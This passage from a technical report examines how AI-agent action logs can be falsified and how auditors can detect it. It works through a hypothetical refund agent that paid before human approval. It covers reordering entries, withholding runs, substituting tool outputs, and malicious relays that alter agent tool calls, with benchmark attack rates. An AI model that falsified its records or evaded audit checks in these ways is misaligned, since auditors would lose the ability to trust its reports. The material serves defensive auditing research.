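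The method is much less useful against a dishonest operator, who can choose to hide the actions that leave no trace in the final state. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of these actions. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was hardly wider than before, so there was no sign of the error.

### Recording an action before it happens

Logging can instead be a condition for acting. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, define a property called agent nonrepudiation. The parties first specify which actions the log must cover, such as tool calls and file changes. For each of these actions, the log must contain an entry that gives three guarantees against everyone, including the operator:

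- Existence: nobody can deny that the action happened or that a particular agent performed it.
- Content: nobody can claim that the inputs or outputs were different from those recorded at the time.
- Order: nobody can claim that the action happened at a different point in the session.

If someone breaks one of these guarantees, the verifier must be able to reject the log and find the altered entry.

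The definition also requires that no covered action is missing from the log. Keita and Homan call a log complete by construction if no covered action can take effect before the system has committed its entry to the log. Telling the agent to log its actions isn't enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. In the refund run, the payment tool would have to wait until the recorder had stored entry 5. That entry could contain the payment request but not the payment company's answer, so the recorder would need to add another entry when it arrived.

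Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a similar rule in a service that decides whether an agent may use a tool. The service stores each decision in a hash chain before it answers, and returns an error if it can't. Shaw ran the service five times with each of 13 faults, such as a database crash or a full disk, and five times without a fault. Across 155,946 requests in these 70 runs, every decision that reached a client was in the log.

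Shaw set the database to confirm writes before they were safely on disk, then crashed it in five runs. The log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, and every chain still passed verification. A crash can therefore remove the end of a log, and the hashes don't help a verifier distinguish this from deliberate deletion.

Writing the entry first can instead leave the log with entries for actions that never happened. The service recorded 287 decisions whose answers never reached the client, and another 4,548 whose answers arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An "allowed" entry therefore shows that the service gave permission, but not that the action took place. The rule also slows the service, since storing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's log could handle about 58 decisions per second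 on the test laptop.

Shaw assumes an honest operator. A dishonest one could delete the newest entries before a signed checkpoint covered them. In the tests, up to several hundred entries at a time were not yet covered. The operator could also change the service so that it no longer waits for the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway to the agent's tools in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose hardware can certify which program is running. The verifier could then check that the gateway ran a published version of the software. A stolen certification key or a hardware weakness could still undermine this check, and the gateway can't record actions that bypass it. The payment company could block such actions by refusing any request that doesn't come through the gateway.

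### Choosing the best of many runs

An operator can mislead a verifier even with a complete and accurate log of a run, by hiding the other runs. Suppose an auditor asks the shop to show that its agent waits for approval before paying a large refund. The agent passes this test only 20% of the time. The shop secretly runs the test ten times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The probability of at least one pass is therefore

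1 - 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The shop has an 89% chance of getting a log it can show the auditor. The log is genuine, and its hashes and anchors are correct.

To interpret a pass, the auditor needs to know how many attempts were made. A good agent that passes 90% of the time is 4.5 times as likely as this poor one to pass a single attempt. If the shop reports only the best of ten attempts, the good agent is just 1.12 times as likely to show a pass, so the result barely helps the auditor tell the two apart. If the auditor sees all ten results and only one is a pass, that is strong evidence for the poor agent, which would produce exactly one pass 27% of the time. The good agent would do so less than once in 100 million times.

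Signing logs doesn't reveal missing attempts. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, is explicitly not designed to prove that something didn't happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose.

Keita and Homan built a system called K-Veritas that counts the runs. They designed it mainly for researchers who report the results of computer experiments. It works as follows:

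1. The researcher starts the experiment through K-Veritas by adding two words in front of the usual command.
2. K-Veritas records what the experiment prints, picks out the reported results and hashes the source code before and after the run. It also measures the use of the processor, memory and disk every second.
3. When the run ends, K-Veritas registers it with an outside signing service, even if the run failed or the researcher interrupted it.
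4. At the end of the session, K-Veritas computes a hash of the whole record and sends it to the service, which signs it with a key that the researcher never has.
5. K-Veritas produces a signed report, which includes the number of runs and how many of them the researcher kept. Anyone can verify the report.

One public record covers the training of a small language model, which took 2 hours and 23 minutes. It lists one run, which the researcher kept, and no failed or interrupted runs. If an operator made ten attempts through K-Veritas, the report would show all ten.

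K-Veritas can also log the actions of an agent. The signing service first signs a statement of which actions the log must cover and when the session began. The hash of this statement starts a hash chain. A small program in front of each tool adds an entry to the chain before it lets an action proceed. At the end, the service signs the final hash, so any later truncation can be detected.

K-Veritas can't count runs outside it. The shop could test its agent on another computer until it found a refund request that the agent always handles correctly, then use that request for the official test. A researcher could also try different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in an experiment) until one gave a good result, then run only that seed through K-Veritas.

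K-Veritas also relies on the computer it runs on. An operator who controls that computer could modify its operating system to feed K-Veritas false output and measurements. The signing service wouldn't detect this, because it receives only hashes.

Anyone who steals the service's signing key can produce valid reports for runs that never happened. Keita and Homan suggest using several independent services, changing keys regularly and having outsiders audit the services. They argue that K-Veritas makes fraud harder, without claiming that it stops every kind. A researcher who could otherwise invent results in a text editor has to run real computations or tamper with the operating system.

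### Keeping the hash but withholding the content

The shop could also withhold entry 4, perhaps citing privacy, and give the auditor only its hash. In a simple hash chain, the auditor could still check the later entries, but couldn't confirm that entries 1 to 3 belong to the same log without an anchor of h_3. *aiAuthZ* avoids this problem by chaining digests of the content.

The auditor could also try to guess the content, as with the edited policy check. Designers can prevent this by adding a random value, called a salt, to the content before hashing it. *PCM* uses a 32-byte salt. Salting protects private data, but it also prevents the auditor from recovering the content without the operator's help.

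Researchers can have good reasons to withhold content. K-Veritas lets them keep files private while including the files' hashes in the signed record. The language model record above leaves out 50 data files in this way. If a court later orders the researcher to produce the files, the hashes will show whether they are the originals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests how an auditor should treat lost records. In one of its examples, a company loses an hour of approval records while moving data to new storage, and an email from that hour has no recorded approval. The auditor can't tell whether the email broke the rules, because its approval may have been in the lost records. The auditor reports that the question is undecidable and that the loss of the records is a separate failure.

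The recorder may also omit a step's content when it first writes the entry. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a log includes every relevant action and whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. If entry 3 of the refund log said only that the database had answered, the log would still have an entry for every step, but the auditor wouldn't learn that the limit was $500.

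## Two vehicle crashes in which the operator held the record

After two crashes of automated vehicles, the company that held the record of what its software had done gave outsiders an incomplete account. A court found that Tesla had negligently failed to hand over data, and the robotaxi company Cruise admitted leaving a fact out of a report. Neither case established that anyone altered a log, and both involved driving systems, not language-model agents.

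### The crash in Key Largo

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he had dropped his phone and was bending down to look for it when the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. This report treats Tesla, rather than McGee, as the operator because Tesla wrote the software and ran the servers that stored the software's records.

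The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what normally happens to the data after such a crash:

1. The car's computer packs the data into one file, called a snapshot, and compresses it.
2. The car sends the file to Tesla over the air.
3. Tesla's system adds the snapshot to an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer.
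4. It then unpacks the file, distributes the contents across its servers and indexes them under an ID for the trip.

Tesla can turn a snapshot into an augmented video, which shows what the car detected and what it was planning to do.

*Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an Electrek article hostile to Tesla, quotes the trial transcripts. It reports that the car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes and "unlinked" its own copy after Tesla's server confirmed receipt. Unlinking a file typically removes its name from the directory but leaves the data in place until the computer reuses the space. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, cites testimony that Teslas do this routinely after such incidents, so the unlinking is not evidence that anyone wanted to hide this crash.

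### Five years without the snapshot

Corporal David Riso investigated the crash for the Florida Highway Patrol. He testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer in May 2019 whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer said that a letter would do and told him what to write in it. Electrek reports that Tesla then sent call logs and an owner's manual, among other things, but not the snapshot.

In June, Riso took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service center. One ran the car's central screen. The other was the Autopilot computer, which still contained the unlinked snapshot. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and, according to Riso, told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the inspection.

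Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo followed in 2022. Starting in May 2023, they asked for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla says it searched its servers and found footage from the forward-facing camera and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot under either ID. It concluded the car had never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court it had no car log data beyond what it had already produced.

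That August, the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that this would put the snapshot at risk, because starting the computer also starts automatic processes such as software updates. It was safer to copy the memory chip bit by bit, including the areas marked as free, and search the copy.

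In October 2024 a hacker known as greentheonly did this search for the plaintiffs. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, he found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. He used the data to make an augmented video of the crash.

Electrek adds that Moore recovered the file's name, its path on Tesla's server and its checksum, computed with the older hash function SHA-1. With these details the plaintiffs could ask for that specific file. Electrek's dates are doubtful. It reports that Tesla produced the file in May 2025, but the court's order of April 14 already states that Tesla had admitted having the data and that the plaintiffs had received everything they had asked for. The upload time is more plausible because it closely follows the crash. Electrek reports that, according to Tesla's access logs, the file was on the server at 6:16 p.m. Pacific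 time, which is 9:16 p.m. in Florida, two minutes after the crash.

### Mistake or concealment?

Both sides agree that Tesla had the snapshot throughout the lawsuit and failed to produce it, but they disagree about why. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla's system had indexed the snapshot correctly and that someone at the company later tried to delete it. They also alleged that Tesla had talked Riso out of requesting it and had tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the alleged defect in the car as proven.

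Tesla answered that it had searched in the usual places and honestly reported what it found. It argued that a more thorough search might have succeeded, but that this did not make the failure deliberate. Its lawyer Joel Smith called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". He told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" the snapshot, because it helped Tesla's case.

Both sides used the snapshot in their arguments. In the augmented video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, distances it would cover in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 62 miles per hour. Smith argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Schreiber also told the jury that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. If so,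 Tesla's claim that it didn't know about the snapshot would be hard to believe, but his statement was not testimony.

The testimony about the server copy is ambiguous. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on the Autopilot team said someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. The plaintiffs' own law firm, Singleton Schreiber, gives a milder version in its summary of press coverage. It says the manager, David Shoemaker, thought the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident and did not know how. These accounts suggest that someone deleted or moved the data, but they don't establish a motive.

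Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the data was never deleted. All of this could be explained if someone removed the index entries and the files stayed on the server, but no court has found that this happened.

Judge Bloom ruled on the allegations three months before the trial. She wrote that she was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information or deliberately attempted to destroy evidence", and called the lapse a "negligent failure". She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs for obtaining and evaluating the snapshot, including lawyers and experts. The plaintiffs had asked for the harshest penalties, which require strong evidence of bad faith, and she found that they had not supplied it, so her ruling doesn't prove that Tesla acted innocently. She also found that the delay had not damaged their case, since they now had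 the data and enough time to use it.

### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The $329 million figure in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) also includes the driver's share.

The verdict does not settle whether Tesla hid the snapshot, because the jury was deciding about the car and its warnings. The dispute over the snapshot may still have influenced the verdict. Tesla says the judge ruled that its handling of the data had no bearing on punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. To support its request for a new trial, Tesla's motion also quotes Missy Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' main experts, who told the press that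 she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits what it owes to $172 million, which the plaintiffs dispute. In July 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes one from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also filed a brief, and its case page lists the appeal as pending.

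### Cruise's report to the regulator

Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco. This account of its case comes from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, in which federal prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California summarize facts that Cruise accepted.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's software did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

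The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash in a video call to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. They didn't mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the rules required the report to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but did not correct the report, even when it filed another one ten days after the crash.

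Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance program and report to the prosecutors every year. The prosecutors can still take the case to court if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years. In setting these terms, they took into account that Cruise had investigated itself, published the findings and parted ways with the employees responsible.

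Cruise wrote a false summary of the crash but did not alter the video, which recorded it accurately. The equivalent in the refund run would be a shop that keeps all seven log entries intact but falsely tells the auditor in a cover letter that a human approved the refund before the agent paid it. Every check on the log would pass, but an auditor who read only the letter would be misled.

### Would an anchor or a second copy have helped?

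If Tesla's cars had deposited a hash of every crash snapshot with an outside authority, Benavides Leon's family could have proved in 2023 that a snapshot had existed, and Tesla could not have altered it unnoticed. But the family could not have recovered the video from the hash, and Tesla could still have said that the upload had failed. To disprove that, they would have needed a receipt from Tesla's server, stored where they could access it. The car did hold a confirmation of receipt, but it was on the same chip as the snapshot, so the family only obtained it when they obtained the snapshot itself.

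The checksum was of limited use for the same reason. It could show whether the file Tesla eventually produced was the one the car had sent, but the plaintiffs' experts had already recovered the whole snapshot and could compare the contents directly.

Anchoring the snapshot also would not have revealed what happened on Tesla's server. To learn that, the court would have needed a log of changes to the indexes, separately anchored outside the company. Such a log might have shown which account removed an entry and when, but not whether the person meant to hide evidence.

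The second copy, which the police had held for most of the five years, settled whether the data existed. It could easily have been lost if a software update had overwritten it or someone had scrapped the car. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman, who was not involved in the case, advises owners to let nobody touch the computer after a serious crash and to document who has custody of its memory card. The lawyer Mike Nelson recalls insurers selling wrecked cars whose parts ended up all over North America. If the police had copied the Autopilot computer's memory chip in June 2019, before anyone switched it on, the plaintiffs would probably have had the snapshot before they sued.

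A copy outside the operator's hands also has to be readable without the operator's help. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today. Customers of the refund shop would be even worse off, because its agent runs on the shop's own machines and leaves no copy of the log with anyone else.

In the Cruise case, an anchor would only have confirmed that the video was genuine, which nobody disputed. NHTSA already had a copy of the video on the day of the false report. The video showed the car moving again after it had stopped, and the report did not mention this, so comparing the two would have exposed the omission at once. Sending crash videos to the regulator automatically would allow such comparisons even when a company is unwilling to share its videos, but someone would still have to watch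 each one to the end.

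## Changing the order of steps

The shop can falsify the refund log by reordering entries, without changing what any of them describes. In the accurate log, entry 5 is the payment of $4,800 and entry 6 is the human approval. If the shop swaps them, the agent appears to have waited for approval. Both events happened, but the swap hides that the agent broke the rule by paying first.

If the entries include times, the shop has to change one of the times too. Suppose the payment company paid at 14:02:10 and the employee clicked "approve" at 14:02:30. Changing the payment time is risky, because the payment company has its own record. The shop can safely move the approval to 14:02:05, since the click happened in its own software. An auditor who compares this log with the payment company's records will find no discrepancy.

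### Swapping stored entries or writing them in a false order

A hash chain depends on the order of the entries as well as their content. The toy chain with the entries 12, 30, 5 and 41 ended in 36. With the last two entries swapped, the third hash is 7 × 17 + 41 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 63, and the fourth is 7 × 63 + 5 = 446, which leaves 58. If the shop swaps stored entries and leaves the old hashes in place, the chain breaks, as it did for every swap in the tests of the Agent Flight Recorder. If the shop recomputes the hashes, only a verifier with the original final hash will detect the swap.

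The shop can avoid even this risk by recording the steps in the false order during the run. Its recorder holds the payment entry back until the approval arrives, then writes the approval as entry 5 and the payment as entry 6. No other version of the log exists, so the chain is valid and a later anchor matches it. In K-Veritas, the system that Keita and Homan built, an entry's position is likewise accurate only if the program that first assigned it did so correctly.

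### Three kinds of order

An honest recorder can also produce this false order. Suppose it writes the entry for a tool call when the call returns, and the payment tool takes 30 seconds to answer. The recorder then writes the approval at 14:02:30 and the payment at 14:02:40, although the money left at 14:02:10. A log can confuse three kinds of order:

- the order in which things happened: payment, then approval
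- the order in which the recorder wrote them down: approval, then payment
- the causal order, meaning which step depended on which: here the payment did not depend on the approval

OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, a standard for software logs, has one field for when an event happened at its source and another for when the collecting system observed it. The source time is optional because the collecting system may not know it. Neither field records whether one event led to another, which matters most for the refund. If a human had approved the refund at 14:02:05 but the payment tool never checked for an approval, the times would look right even though the control had failed.

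### Concurrent tool calls

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, and the harness may run them at the same time. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order and the customer's past refunds together. Neither lookup needs the other's result, but a log that records steps in a single sequence has to list one first. If the order lookup is listed first, a reader might wrongly conclude that the agent checked the past refunds because of something it found in the order record.

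*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) shows that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can reorder the effects of tool calls. This is harmless for two lookups, but it matters if two payments draw on the same balance and only one can succeed. Khan prevented the reordering with a program that enforces a fixed order. In a test designed to provoke reordering, it occurred in all 1,000 trials without such a program and in none of 1,000 with one. These trials did not use live agents.

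A partial order specifies only which steps must have come before others, which avoids choosing an arbitrary order for the rest. If a policy check needs the results of two independent lookups, both must come before the check, but either lookup can come first. Two different logs therefore fit the partial order equally well. With four independent lookups, 24 logs would fit.

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) presents a method for inferring the partial order of steps from many logs of successful runs. If two lookups appear in different orders across the logs, they are probably independent. An auditor could use this method to learn that the shop's approvals normally precede its payments, but not to establish whether approval preceded payment in a particular refund.

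A recorder can also mark which events were independent. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built puts all events into one sequence but can tag those that ran in parallel, so a verifier knows that their order has no significance. A dishonest shop would gain little by giving the payment and the approval the same tag, because the rule requires the approval to come first.

### Recording what each step depended on

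*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) builds causal order into the log. Each entry names the earlier entries it depends on, and two entries with no path between them count as concurrent. An entry for an action with real effects must point to the decision that allowed it. If two actions change the same resource, the log must also establish which came first. The refund's payment entry would therefore need a link to an approval, and no approval existed at 14:02:10. But the security proof assumes an honest recorder. A shop that writes the payment entry late can link it to the later approval, and the log will still pass the check.

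When several programs share a run, they can track causal order with vector clocks. Each program counts its own events and attaches all the counters it has to every message. The receiving program replaces any of its counters that are lower than those in the message. The table lists the counters for the agent, the payment company and the approval screen, in that order. Receiving a message and acting on it count as one event.

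| Event | Actual run | Run that waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests approval | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Human approves | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Agent sends payment request | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| Payment company pays | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) |

One event is in another's causal past if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. In the run that waits, the approval's counters are (1, 0, 1) and the payment's are (2, 1, 1), so the approval is in the payment's causal past. In the actual run, the approval's third counter is higher than the payment's, so the payment can't have depended on the approval.

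According to *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026), vector clocks reproduce the causal order exactly, but this can differ from the order in real time. The auditor can't tell from the counters for the actual run that the payment came 20 seconds earlier, but doesn't need to, because a payment that didn't depend on an approval breaks the rule either way. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) uses vector clocks to check conditions on an event's causal past. One such condition could be that every large payment has an approval in its past.

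The shop could invent the counters and send the payment company (2, 0, 1). A hash is harder to invent if the employee signs each approval with a private key that the shop doesn't have, and the payment request has to include the hash of the signed approval. Nobody can compute this hash before the employee signs, and the shop can't add it to a request it has already sent. So if the payment company has a request with the right hash, the approval came first. This protection fails if the employee signs approvals in advance for the shop to use as it likes.

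*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in a related design, a gateway carries out an action only after a human has approved that same action, and that each approval works at most once. The proof holds no matter what the agent lies about, as long as the human decides from the trusted fields on the approval card rather than from the agent's explanation. The guarantee fails if the agent can enroll as the approver before the human does. The proof assumes that the adversary is the agent, so it doesn't cover a shop that modifies its own gateway.

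### Clocks, counters and timestamps

Two clocks rarely agree exactly. Heinzl and Nissl explain that timestamps prove which of two events came first only if they differ by more than the possible errors of both clocks combined. If the shop's clock and the payment company's clock may each be wrong by up to two seconds, an approval stamped three seconds before the payment could have come after it. With a difference of five seconds, the order would be certain, provided nobody had tampered with the clocks or the records.

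Errors can be much larger than this. The survey cites a 2007 study in which only about 74% of about 8,000 web servers were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Heinzl and Nissl also checked the full texts of 160 papers, most of them on detecting or investigating intrusions. None of the systems they described had a stated numerical limit on how far apart the clocks might be after synchronization, although any order inferred from timestamps on different machines depends on that limit.

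Better clocks don't help against deliberate forgery. The survey warns that forged times can be consistent with one another, so finding no contradictions doesn't prove they are genuine. Investigators can sometimes compare them with an event whose time they know independently. The payment is such an event, but it helps date the approval only if evidence from outside the shop links the two.

A recorder can avoid the problem of clock error by numbering its entries. The numbers show the order in which it assigned them, and a missing number suggests a missing entry, but they don't show when anything happened. Rhodes and Kang treat ordinary clock times as advisory and rely on the recorder's own time and sequence numbers, which they assume never run backwards.

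A trusted timestamp shows only that a hash existed by a certain time. A stamp from 14:03:00 is consistent with an approval at either 14:02:05 or 14:02:30. To prove that the approval preceded the payment at 14:02:10, the shop would need a stamp from before the payment. An honest shop therefore has a reason to get each approval stamped before it pays.

A later timestamp can't show that an entry was backdated. Preparing an entry in advance and presenting it as new is easier to prevent, by requiring the entry to contain a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of the latest block on a public blockchain. The entry must then have been created between the block and the timestamp, though the action it describes may have happened outside that period.

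If the system commits each entry before taking the action it describes, as K-Veritas does, the payment entry is older than the payment. The shop could still rewrite its stored log, so the verifier also needs an anchor made after the payment entry but before the payment. That anchor would cover the payment entry and everything before it, so the shop could not later insert an approval before the payment entry.

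### An anchor every 100 events

Suppose a system logs one event per second and anchors its log after every 100 events. The payment is event 130 and the approval is event 150. Before the anchor at second 200, the shop can swap the two events and recompute the hashes. The anchor then preserves the false order.

Suppose the payment is event 190 and the approval is event 210. The anchor at second 200 covers the payment but not the approval, so the shop can't move the approval ahead of the payment. With an anchor every 100 seconds, if the payment happens at a random moment and the approval comes 20 seconds later, the chance that an anchor falls between them is 20%. With an anchor every ten events, one would always fall between them.

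The shop might respond by delaying the payment entry until after the approval at second 210. The payment company's records show the payment at second 190, so if the rules require an entry before each payment, the batch anchored at about second 200 should contain that entry. The auditor would have to know that rule and obtain those records to notice that the entry was late.

### Agents, sub-agents and regrouped events

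A log can also misrepresent which agent took a step. Suppose the shop runs a refund agent and a complaints agent, and the refund agent starts a sub-agent to make payments. Keita and Homan describe such a system as a forest. Each independent agent is the root of a tree, and its sub-agents are branches that can start sub-agents of their own. Actions in different branches may be concurrent, so the actions in the forest are only partially ordered.

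Every entry names the agent that acted and the independent agent at the root of its tree. An entry that starts a sub-agent also contains the new agent's identifier, so a verifier can rebuild the whole forest from the entries. If the shop later attributes the $4,800 payment to the complaints agent, perhaps because that agent has a higher limit, the entry's hash changes and the verifier can locate the altered entry. The hashes can't reveal the error if the recorder named the wrong agent from the start.

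Security researchers studied a similar problem before AI agents became common. A web server may run for months and handle requests from thousands of people. An investigator who uses the server's log to trace a stolen file can end up linking the file to every connection the server ever had. Investigation tools therefore divide the log into units of work, such as single requests, and use typical messages and system events to recognise where each unit begins and ends.

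*Validating the Integrity of Audit Logs Against Execution Repartitioning Attacks* (Yagemann, Noureddine and colleagues, 2021) showed that an intruder can manipulate the boundaries between requests in a log. After exploiting a flaw in the server, the intruder can make it produce false signs that a request has ended, so that a theft seems to belong to a different request. The intruder can also delay the theft until an innocent visitor's request triggers it, so that the visitor looks responsible. Because the manipulation happens before the events are stored, a hash chain over the stored log does not detect it.

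Their defense, called MARSARA, compares the log with a second record that the processor makes:

1. Before the program goes into use, MARSARA learns from test runs which paths through the code lead to which log messages.
2. While the program runs, the processor records the path it actually takes.
3. During an investigation, MARSARA compares the path with the log and ignores events that don't fit when it draws the boundaries between units.

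The researchers attacked two web servers and a proxy server. Without the check, all three attacks separated the intruder's request from its consequences, but none did with MARSARA. In attack-free tests of 14 programs, MARSARA wrongly flagged at most 2.82% of a program's events. Such an error may leave unrelated events linked, which slows an investigation but doesn't hide the intruder. The programs ran 8.7% slower on average and 17% slower at most.

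Yagemann and colleagues assume that the core of the operating system is intact and that the audit data arrive in the correct order, but a dishonest operator controls both. The shop wouldn't need to exploit a flaw, because its recorder could file the payment under another customer's refund by giving it that refund's run identifier.

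## Substituting the output of a tool

Entry 3 of the refund log records the refund limit that the order database returned, $500. The shop wants the entry to show $5,000, because a $4,800 refund would then need no approval. It can change the figure at either of two points. In the first variant, the model reads the true limit and the recorder writes a false one. In the second, the harness replaces the figure before the model sees it, and the log accurately records what the model read.

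| | Database returned | Model read | Log says |
|---|---|---|---|
| First variant | $500 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Second variant | $500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

In the first variant, the agent paid despite a limit it had read, and the log hides the agent's mistake. In the second, the agent acted correctly on the information it had, and the log hides that the shop deceived it.

The first variant is harder to keep consistent. The policy check in entry 4 used the $500 limit and required human approval. That result contradicts a logged limit of $5,000, so the shop has to falsify entry 4 as well. The model may also have mentioned the $500 limit in one of its messages. In the second variant, the harness can pass the false limit to the policy check too, which then allows the payment without further forgery. Everything after entry 3 follows from the false limit, and an auditor who repeats the policy check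 with the logged inputs will get the logged result.

### Why a hash chain accepts both

Unlike a later edit to a true entry, a substitution during the run leaves no earlier version of the log to compare with. In the toy chain with the entries 12, 30, 5 and 41, let the third entry stand for the refund limit, with 5 for $500 and 50 for $5,000. A recorder that writes 50 from the start computes:

- h_3 = 7 × 17 + 50 = 169, which leaves 72
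- h_4 = 7 × 72 + 41 = 545, which leaves 60

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets the same values, ending in 60, which matches the anchor. With the true limit, the chain would have ended in 36, but nobody computed that value, so nobody can produce it as evidence.

The hash function processes the entry that the recorder passes to it, not the answer that left the database. A valid chain therefore shows that the log still contains what the recorder wrote. In the second variant, the recorder can work correctly and never have been modified by the shop, since the figure was already false when it reached the recorder.

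Signing the agent's tool calls doesn't help either. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) describes a scheme in which every tool call carries a keyed hash. The hash confirms who sent the call and that nobody changed it on the way. A call that the agent forms after reading a malicious tool output still gets a valid signature, so the $4,800 payment in the refund run would pass. The scheme also has a table of permitted tools and arguments, which could refuse large refunds whatever limit the model is working from, but in the refund run the shop would write that table.

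### Relays between agents and model providers

The harness can swap the figure because tool outputs pass through it as plain text. A relay, a service that forwards requests from the harness to the model provider and returns the replies, has similar power. Customers use relays because they are cheaper, offer many providers' models through one account, or work in regions that a provider doesn't serve.

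Both connections are encrypted, but the relay decrypts each request before forwarding it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every prompt, reply, tool input and tool output therefore exists in plain text inside the relay. Tool outputs pass through the relay because the harness includes them in its next request to the model.

A study from May 2026 examined what a malicious relay can do to agents whose users supply their own provider key. Nothing links the tool call the agent carries out to the one the model produced, so the relay can change the call on the way and the agent will carry out the changed version.

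The study reports that roughly 88% of mainstream agents use such configurations, but 23 of the 25 applications in its own sample do, which is 92%. The difference is one application, which matters little in so small a sample. Neither figure measures how many users send their traffic through a relay, let alone a malicious one.

The researchers ran their own relay with five models and let it change one part of the model's tool call. They used four benchmarks:

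- SWE-bench Django asks agents to fix real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. With the relay interfering, 69.0% of the fixes failed a hidden security test, compared with 10.5% without interference.
- APPS consists of programming problems. Of the solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness that the relay had introduced.
- Agent Security Bench (ASB) gives agents tools for ten different jobs. The relay got them to carry out its own action in 89.1% of cases, ranging from 61.9% to 99.4% depending on the model.
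- AgentDojo gives agents everyday tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel. The relay succeeded in 72.5% of cases, and the agents often still completed the user's own task, which makes the change harder to notice.

These percentages have different denominators. On Django, 51.7% of the altered fixes passed the public tests. That rate is separate from the 69.0%, so the 69.0% isn't the share of fixes that both looked correct and were insecure. On APPS, 62.4% of the altered solutions passed the public tests, so about 62% of all tasks ended with a solution that passed and was insecure. The 69.0% for Django comes from only 12 bugs, each given once to five models, and its 95% interval is about 58% to 77%.

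A developer would have had little chance of noticing, because the public tests, the agent's own check, the list of code changes and the execution log all looked normal. The best of several content filters caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions when the researchers allowed it to flag 5% of the honest ones. Such filters look for suspicious content, but the altered code was ordinary and plausible.

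The relay in these tests changed the model's requests, not the tools' replies, so the percentages don't measure how often a false refund limit would mislead an agent. A smaller comparison in the study is closer to that case, because the relay changed the request on its way to the model, which is the route that tool outputs take. The effect varied widely with the task. The relay succeeded in 98.9% of ASB cases and produced insecure fixes in 55.6% of Django cases, but in none of the APPS cases.

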